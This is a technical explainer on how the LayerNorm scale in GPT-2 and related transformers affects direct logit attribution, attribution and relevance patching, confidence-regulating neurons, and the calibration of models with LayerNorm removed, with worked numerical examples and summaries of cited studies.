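Removing a component changes σ enough to matter even if the component is perpendicular to all the others. Suppose r is the sum of 100 perpendicular components of equal length, each adding 0.15 to a logit of 15. Removing one leaves 99% of the squared length, so σ falls by about 0.5%. The total contribution of the other 99 then rises from 14.85 to about 14.925, so the direct effect is about 0.075. Direct logit attribution gives 0.15, twice as much.

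### The error in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues computed both measures for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. They used the logit of the correct next token and summarized the error as

average |DLA − DE| / average |DE|

The error was 49% of the average direct effect in the original model (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%) and 58% in the vanilla fine-tuned model (39% to 75%). The intervals overlap too much to conclude that fine-tuning increased the error. In the LN-free model the error was exactly zero, which follows from the formula because σ and σ′ are the same constant.

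The 49% can't serve as a correction factor. Baroni and colleagues divided one average by the other because they saw no consistent proportion between the two measures across samples. The proportion can vary because the error in the formula depends on the rest of the logit and on the change in σ, neither of which has to be proportional to the component's own contribution. An individual head's relative error may be much smaller or larger than 49%.

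In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) treat the rescaling that follows a head's removal as a form of self-repair. They estimate that it offsets around 30% of the head's direct effect on average across many layers, with the share for each token capped between 0 and 100%.

An error of this size can occur even when σ varies only modestly across prompts. If the rest of a logit is 15 and a typical direct effect is 0.2, a change in σ of about 0.65% produces an error equal to 49% of the effect. A poor constant causes a different kind of error, because it rescales only the component's own small contribution. Dividing by a constant that is 5% too large would lower that contribution from 0.20 to 0.19. The 1% change in σ rescaled the remaining 14.8 of the logit, which turned a direct effect of 0.05 into an attribution of 0.20.

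A low CV at the final normalization therefore supports using one constant to compute attributions, but it is not evidence that those attributions match the effects of removing a component.

### Single logits and logit differences

Part of the error on single logits has no effect on the model's predictions. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the direct effect. Suppose every logit in the first example had an extra −50 from the rest of the residual vector. The rest would then contribute −35.2 to the token's logit, and a 1% fall in σ would take it to −35.56. The direct effect would be 0.56 instead of 0.05, although removing the component would change the probabilities in the same way in both cases.

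Taking the difference between two logits cancels whatever they share. If the rest of the model adds 14.8 to the correct token's logit and 12 to a wrong one's, and the component adds 0.2 to the correct one only, removing the component lowers the difference from 3 to 2.8/0.99, or 2.83. The direct effect on the difference is therefore 0.17, much closer to the attribution of 0.20.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the rescaling term for logit differences. They used indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence such as "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They zeroed the heads that copy the correct name to the output and compared the logits of the two names.

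In six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the removed heads had contributed 0.76 to 0.89 logits at the cached scale. The change in the final scale offset an average of 0.009 to 0.120 logits of this loss, or 1% to 15%. In GPT-2 XL, it never offset more than 0.21 logits, and when more than about 140 heads were removed, it made the drop in logits slightly larger.

These percentages are far below 49%, but the measurements differ. Gupta and colleagues averaged the term with its sign, so positive and negative values could cancel between prompts, whereas the GPT-2 Small test averaged absolute errors. They also removed groups of heads chosen for their large contributions, where a small change in σ matters least. The 49% for GPT-2 Small covers all heads, including many that probably have little effect on the token in question.

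Changes in other components can affect logit differences more than the change in the final scale does. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed ten heads in GPT-2 XL, changes in the outputs of the remaining heads and MLP layers restored 0.83 logits, while the change in the final scale restored about 0.14. Direct logit attribution and the direct effect both omit the 0.83 because they hold the other components' outputs fixed.

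### The term that freezing drops

For very small changes, the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) gives the error of a frozen scale exactly. Leaving out ε and the gain, normalizing a centred vector x has the Jacobian

∂(x/σ)/∂x = (1/σ)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

Treating σ as a constant keeps the I/σ term of the derivative and drops the xxᵀ term. The dropped term removes the part of any change that points along x. If a change v is perpendicular to x, that part is zero and freezing σ adds no error. If v points along x, the true derivative gives zero, but the frozen one gives v/σ. At angles in between, the part along x is a fraction of v's length equal to the cosine of the angle between v and x.

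The effect of the dropped term on a logit is

−(x·v/‖x‖²) · (x·u/σ)

For a small change, the term x·v/‖x‖² in the first factor is the proportional change in σ, and the second factor is the whole logit. This is the same error as in the removal formula, where a small proportional change is multiplied by a large number.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes this derivative in words and guesses that it matters little for small patches, because uncorrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. This is a good reason to expect a small error in the normalized vector, but a weaker reason to expect a small relative error in a logit. The change is usually almost perpendicular to u as well, so its own contribution to the logit can be as small as the dropped term.

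### Replacing a component instead of removing it

The frozen derivative is wrong for infinitesimal changes along x, but it can be the better estimate for a large change. In activation patching, for example, the replacement activation comes from another prompt and may have about the same norm as the original, in which case σ hardly changes.

Suppose the clean and corrupted residual vectors both have length 10 and the cosine between them is 0.8. The clean vector then has a component of 8 along the corrupted vector and 6 perpendicular to it, so the patch adds −2 along the corrupted vector and 6 perpendicular to it. With σ frozen, the estimate through the normalization step is exact, because σ is the same for both vectors. The ordinary gradient omits the −2 and predicts a vector with components of 10 along the corrupted vector and 6 perpendicular to it.

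The 100-component example shows how removal differs:

| Change to one component | True change in the logit | Estimate with σ frozen | Estimate from the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | −0.075 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Replace it with one of equal length that adds nothing to the logit | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |

The replacement here is perpendicular to all 100 original components. Freezing the scale gives the exact effect of this replacement, while the ordinary gradient misses the effect entirely. When the component is removed instead, the two estimates are equally far from the true effect, on opposite sides.

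So a similar σ across prompts helps in one kind of intervention. It only has to be similar at the same position in the two prompts being compared, rather than constant across all text. Prompts that differ only in their names probably come close to this at many positions.

### Attribution patching without LayerNorm

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of such replacements. Nanda found that it worked well in GPT-2 Small for most layer and head outputs, but badly for the first MLP layer and for whole residual vectors. Nanda had expected it to work almost perfectly for residual vectors near the end of the model, where little computation remains, and blamed LayerNorm when it did not. As a remedy, Nanda suggested treating σ as a constant, at least in models that don't use normalization to compute anything important.

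An LN-free model allows a direct test of this explanation. Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching in the vanilla and LN-free versions of GPT-2 Small. They used the 480 indirect-object prompts mentioned earlier, which vary in names, places and objects, and paired each prompt with versions that had the names in other orders. They patched the residual vector before each block, where attribution patching is known to work poorly.

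Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. For each layer, the improvement is the vanilla model's total absolute error over token positions minus the LN-free model's. The average improvement was −0.026 in units of the normalized logit difference, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. The LN-free model was slightly worse on average, by much less than the variation between layers.

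Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinear steps. Attention still uses softmax, and the MLP layers still use GELU. A linear estimate can be badly wrong at either step when a patch replaces everything the model has computed at a position.

The result is good evidence that removing LayerNorm doesn't fix attribution patching on this task, but weaker evidence that LayerNorm causes little of the error in the original model. The vanilla and LN-free models have different weights, and removing LayerNorm could have eliminated one source of error while making the remaining nonlinear steps harder to approximate. Freezing σ only in the gradient avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model.

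### Relevance propagation with a fixed denominator

Researchers who study which inputs a network relies on had reached the frozen scale by another route. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, started from a common method that multiplies each input by its gradient and treats the product as that input's relevance. They wanted relevance to be conserved, meaning that the total stays the same as it passes backwards through each layer. For LayerNorm without its gain and bias, they proved that

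total relevance before = (1 − Var/(Var + ε)) × total relevance after

where Var is the variance of the vector's entries. With a variance of 9 and an ε of 0.00001, only about a millionth of the relevance survives. The reason is in the Jacobian, which gives practically zero when multiplied by x.

Ali and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant when they compute the gradient, which restores the total. Direct logit attribution also conserves the total, since its terms add up to the logit apart from the biases. But each term can still differ from the effect of removing that component. In the 100-component example, the attributions add up to 15, while the direct effects add up to only about 7.5.

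*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to attribution patching. Its method, relevance patching, changes some of the rules in the backward pass and needs about as much compute as attribution patching. The paper compares both methods with activation patching on 100 indirect-object prompts, each corrupted by swapping the two names. The table gives the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching.

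| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The model recomputes σ during activation patching, so these results show that an estimate can ignore changes in σ and still predict the outcome of a run that includes them. This is expected if the swapped activations have similar lengths.

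This need not contradict the result from the LN-free model, because relevance patching also changes the gradient through GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat that factor as a constant. At an input of −1, the ordinary slope is about −0.08 and the frozen factor is about 0.16, so they differ in sign. In the GPT-2 models they changed both the LayerNorm and GELU rules, and the table shows the combined effect. If GELU causes most of the error, relevance patching would help a great deal even though removing LayerNorm would not.

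The two tests also measured accuracy differently. If every estimate is too large by the same factor, that error adds to the sum of absolute errors but doesn't affect the correlation. An estimate could therefore rank positions and layers much better without having a smaller total error.

To separate the two causes, one could freeze only σ in the backward pass of the original GPT-2 Small, then only the GELU factor, then both, using the same prompts and both accuracy measures each time. Freezing the GELU factor in the LN-free model would show how much of that model's remaining error comes from the MLP layers.

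Other work supports changing the gradient but doesn't isolate the effect of σ either. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* combines a frozen scale with a correction for places where the network multiplies two quantities computed from the same input. An ordinary gradient counts such an input twice. The combination improves results considerably more than either change alone.

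*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used relevance patching to find the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. The researchers froze the RMSNorm scale, the attention weights and part of the MLP activation function. In almost all settings, their method found better sets of components than integrated gradients, which averages gradients at several points and needed ten backward passes here. In tests on the original model, with nothing frozen, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of its preference for the right verb form.

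Relevance patching did no better overall than ordinary attribution patching on a benchmark that traces connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers. Both averaged 0.08 over five tasks, where zero is perfect and random choice scores 0.74. Two versions of integrated gradients did slightly worse, with 0.10 and 0.16. On the indirect-object task all four methods scored 0.01, so there was almost no error for a frozen scale to correct. Each connection carries the output of only one component, usually a small part of the residual vector, and Nanda expected ordinary gradients to work well for patches that small.

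## What the final scale does for the model's confidence

Using a cached scale at the last normalization gives the wrong direct effect for a component, because removing the component changes σ. Some neurons in GPT-2 affect the output almost entirely by changing σ.

### The final scale works like a temperature

With x for the centred last residual vector, u for a token's unembedding direction with the gain folded in, and b for the fixed part of the logit that comes from the bias, a token's logit is

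logit = (x·u)/σ + b

If σ grows and x·u stays the same, every logit moves towards its fixed part b. The gaps between the tokens' logits narrow and the probabilities become more even, much as they do when a user raises the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the model picks a token. Apart from the effect of b, the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

Small changes in σ can matter here because probabilities depend exponentially on logits. Suppose one token leads each of the other 50,256 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary by 10 logits, which gives it a probability of 30.5%. If σ rises by 1%, the lead falls to 9.9 and the probability to 28.4%. If σ rises by 10% instead, the probability falls to 15.0%.

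The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p ln p over all tokens, measures how spread out the probability is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and 10.8 nats when every token in GPT-2's vocabulary is equally likely.

### Neurons that act through the scale

A neuron in an MLP layer multiplies a fixed vector, its output weights, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer that have unusually large output weights but affect all logits almost equally. They call these entropy neurons, and other researchers call them confidence neurons. Their output weights stay large despite weight decay, so they are probably useful.

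The confidence neurons write almost exclusively to directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. In GPT-2 Small, these are about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream, which Stolfo and colleagues call an effective null space. Adding a vector in this space leaves x·u nearly unchanged for every token but can still raise σ.

For example, if a residual vector has length 100 and no component in the null space, a neuron that adds a vector of length 50 there raises the total length to √(100² + 50²) ≈ 111.8, which shrinks the logits by 10.6%, apart from the bias. An addition of length 14 would raise σ by only 1%. Because the squares of perpendicular lengths add, a neuron needs large weights to change σ much in this way. Direct logit attribution, which uses the cached scale, would assign both additions zero effect.

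To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value (mean ablation) and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with σ recomputed and once with the cached σ. (They call the result with the cached σ the direct effect, whereas Baroni and colleagues use that term for the result with σ recomputed.) The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six confidence neurons. In some cases, the effect measured with the cached σ was only a small fraction of the effect with σ recomputed.

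The final scale accounts for about 80% of the confidence neurons' effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. The cause of the difference is unclear. Training with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, produced a larger null space, and Stolfo and colleagues suspect that this encourages confidence neurons to form.

One of the strongest of these neurons, neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer, makes the model less confident. It slightly raises the loss when the model's top prediction is right, but prevents very high losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation limited the loss.

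The neuron is also active on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 tokens of web text and repeated them, which makes the second copy easy to predict. When they capped neuron 2378 at its average activation in the first copy, the entropy in the second copy fell by up to 70%. The neuron's activity on the second copy comes from induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. When the researchers forced three of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation dropped almost to its level in the first copy.

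At the last normalization, σ therefore depends partly on the text. Replacing it with a constant removes that dependence, even if the constant fits the average token well.

Other neurons adjust confidence without using the scale. In Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is, which moves the prediction towards or away from the token frequencies. Holding the scale constant would not disable this mechanism.

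### The same neurons in an LN-free model

Baroni and colleagues looked for confidence neurons in the original, vanilla and LN-free versions of GPT-2 Medium. They ranked the neurons in the last MLP layer by the size of their output weights divided by the variance of their effect across tokens. The same three neurons, 1083, 1108 and 3144, ranked highest in all three models.

They then mean-ablated each neuron on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. In the original model, each ablation raised the loss, and ablating neuron 3144 raised it the most. The effects were smaller in the vanilla model and disappeared in the LN-free one.

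The algebra practically guarantees the LN-free result. Only the final normalization and the unembedding come after the last MLP layer, so if the normalization divides by a constant, a vector in the null space can't change the logits. The neurons probably kept their large weights because a few hundred training steps weren't enough to shrink them. The weaker effect in the vanilla model is harder to explain. Baroni and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning slightly reduced the null space, so the neurons' output overlaps with directions that do affect the logits.

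Ablating all three neurons together in the original Medium model lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. This is plausible if the model's confidence was already about right on average, because slightly sharper predictions would then lower the loss on tokens the model gets right by about as much as they raise it on the others. So a small change in loss doesn't show that the final scale has little effect on the predictions.

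### Entropy and calibration after removal

The LN-free models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 nats in the original to 2.53 in the LN-free version, which is equivalent to going from an even choice among 17.5 tokens to an even choice among 12.6.

Lower entropy would be an improvement if the predictions were also more accurate, so Baroni and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 70% confident in a set of predictions but right on 65% of them has a gap of 0.05. The error in the LN-free Medium model was 0.034, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.033 to 0.035.

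For the original model, the July 2025 version of the paper gives an error of 0.0019, which is outside its stated interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since 0.019 fits the interval and is close to the 0.022 reported for the original XL. If so, the error rose by a factor of 1.8, not 18. The conference slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* give no calibration figures, so anyone quoting the number would need to check it in the full 2026 paper.

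The comparison in Medium is with the original model, so it includes the effect of fine-tuning on OpenWebText. For XL, Baroni and colleagues also report the vanilla model, measured on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile:

| GPT-2 XL | Original | Vanilla fine-tuned | LN-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.542 | 2.540 | 2.568 |
| Entropy | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| Loss minus entropy | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
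| Expected calibration error | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

Entropy is the average loss a model would have if its probabilities were exactly right, so a loss above the entropy suggests overconfidence. By this measure, fine-tuning added 0.036 nats of overconfidence to XL, and removing LayerNorm added only 0.005 more. The LN-free XL has a higher entropy than the vanilla one. Fine-tuning could likewise explain some of the drop in Medium's entropy.

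Losing the confidence neurons probably isn't the whole explanation either. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three of these neurons lowered the entropy by roughly 0.09 nats, about a quarter of the 0.33-nat gap with the LN-free version. In the original GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three lowered the entropy to the LN-free model's 2.785, but the losses still differed by about 0.06 nats, nearly as much as before the ablation.

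Baroni and colleagues therefore caution that other factors contribute to the overconfidence. They suggest that attention and MLP layers may regulate confidence less well when the lengths of their input vectors vary more. The 2026 slides still list its cause as a question for follow-up work.

### How training changes the length of the last vector

Another possible cause is that cross-entropy loss can reward a model for lengthening its last residual vector. Kanavalau and colleagues analyse this with three propositions about the radial gradient, which is the part of the loss gradient that points along the vector h and determines whether a small training step makes h longer or shorter.

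**With a final normalization, the radial gradient is zero.** This follows from the Jacobian of the normalization step, which gives zero for a change along the vector itself:

∇ℓ·h = 0

This holds for any differentiable loss ℓ, exactly if ε is zero and very nearly otherwise.

**Without it, cross-entropy pushes the length up once the correct token leads.** If the logits z are a linear function of h, then

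∇ℓ·h = Σ pᵢzᵢ − z_y

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and y is the correct token. The sum is the average logit, weighted by the model's own probabilities. If the correct token leads every other by at least m, this average is below z_y, and

∇ℓ·h ≤ −(1 − p_y)m

The right-hand side is negative, so a small gradient step lengthens h. Suppose there are only two tokens, with a logit of 2 for the correct one and 0 for the other. The correct token then has a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.127. The radial gradient is −0.24, and making h 10% longer lowers the loss to 0.105. Lengthening h further always lowers the loss a little more. Kanavalau and colleagues call this tendency logit chasing.

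The proposition doesn't cover tokens the model gets wrong. If the correct token in this example were the one with logit 0, the same formula would give a radial gradient of +1.76, a much stronger push, this time to shorten the vector. Whether the overall push is to lengthen or shorten the vector depends on how often the model is right and how confident it is. In the TinyStories models, logits grew rapidly when the final normalization was removed and nothing else controlled the vector's length.

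**A fixed-target loss pulls the length back.** Kanavalau and colleagues add a penalty on the distance between each token's final scale and a target s:

L_aux = λ(σ − s)²

Ignoring ε, the penalty's radial gradient is 2λσ(σ − s), so the penalty shortens the vector during training when σ is above the target s and lengthens it when σ is below. With λ = 0.1 and s = 10, the penalty balances the push of −0.24 in the two-token example when σ is about 10.12, which is 1.2% above the target.

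The target is a moving average of σ from the start of training, frozen when the gate begins to close. In the TinyStories models without a final normalization, the penalty strongly suppressed logit growth.

Baroni and colleagues' auxiliary loss doesn't have this effect, because its target is the current batch's average. If every σ doubled from 10 to 20, that loss would stay at zero, while the fixed-target loss would rise by 10 nats at λ = 0.1. Logit chasing could therefore have contributed to the overconfidence of their LN-free models, although this seems untested. One test would be to divide an LN-free model's logits by a single number fitted on held-out text. If that removed most of the calibration error, the main problem would be the overall size of the logits rather than the removal of per-token adjustments.

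The propositions treat h as if training moved it directly, but training changes the weights. A model with a final LayerNorm can still become more confident by increasing the gain or the unembedding weights. These changes affect all tokens, whereas a longer h raises the confidence of one prediction.

### Freezing the final scale or the internal ones

With LayerNorm, the logits depend only on the direction of the last residual vector, so the model can lower its confidence by putting more of the vector in the unembedding's null space. If the final scale is replaced with a constant, the null-space component no longer affects the logits, but the vector's length does. A vector 10% longer in the same direction then gives logits 10% larger, apart from the bias.

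An error in an internal scale affects confidence less directly than an error in the final scale, which no later step removes. The internal error changes the input to one layer, and computing the final scale, rather than treating it as a constant, still removes any error in the overall length of the last vector.

This is consistent with gated models being more fragile when they also replace the final scale. Kanavalau and colleagues found that gradients throughout the TinyStories models without a final normalization differed in size from those in models that kept it. The fixed-target loss removed most of this difference. Keeping the final normalization also slows the model only slightly, because it runs once per token while the internal ones run in every block.

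For attribution, a cached final scale is enough to determine which tokens a component favours, but not how the component changes the model's confidence. Measuring that requires recomputing σ after removing the component, which takes only one extra vector norm. LN-free models can't be used to study how confidence neurons work, because those neurons don't work there. The gated GPT-2 models that keep their final LayerNorm may be more useful, because their internal scales are constant but a vector in the null space can still change the final σ. It seems that nobody has tested whether the confidence neurons still work in those models.
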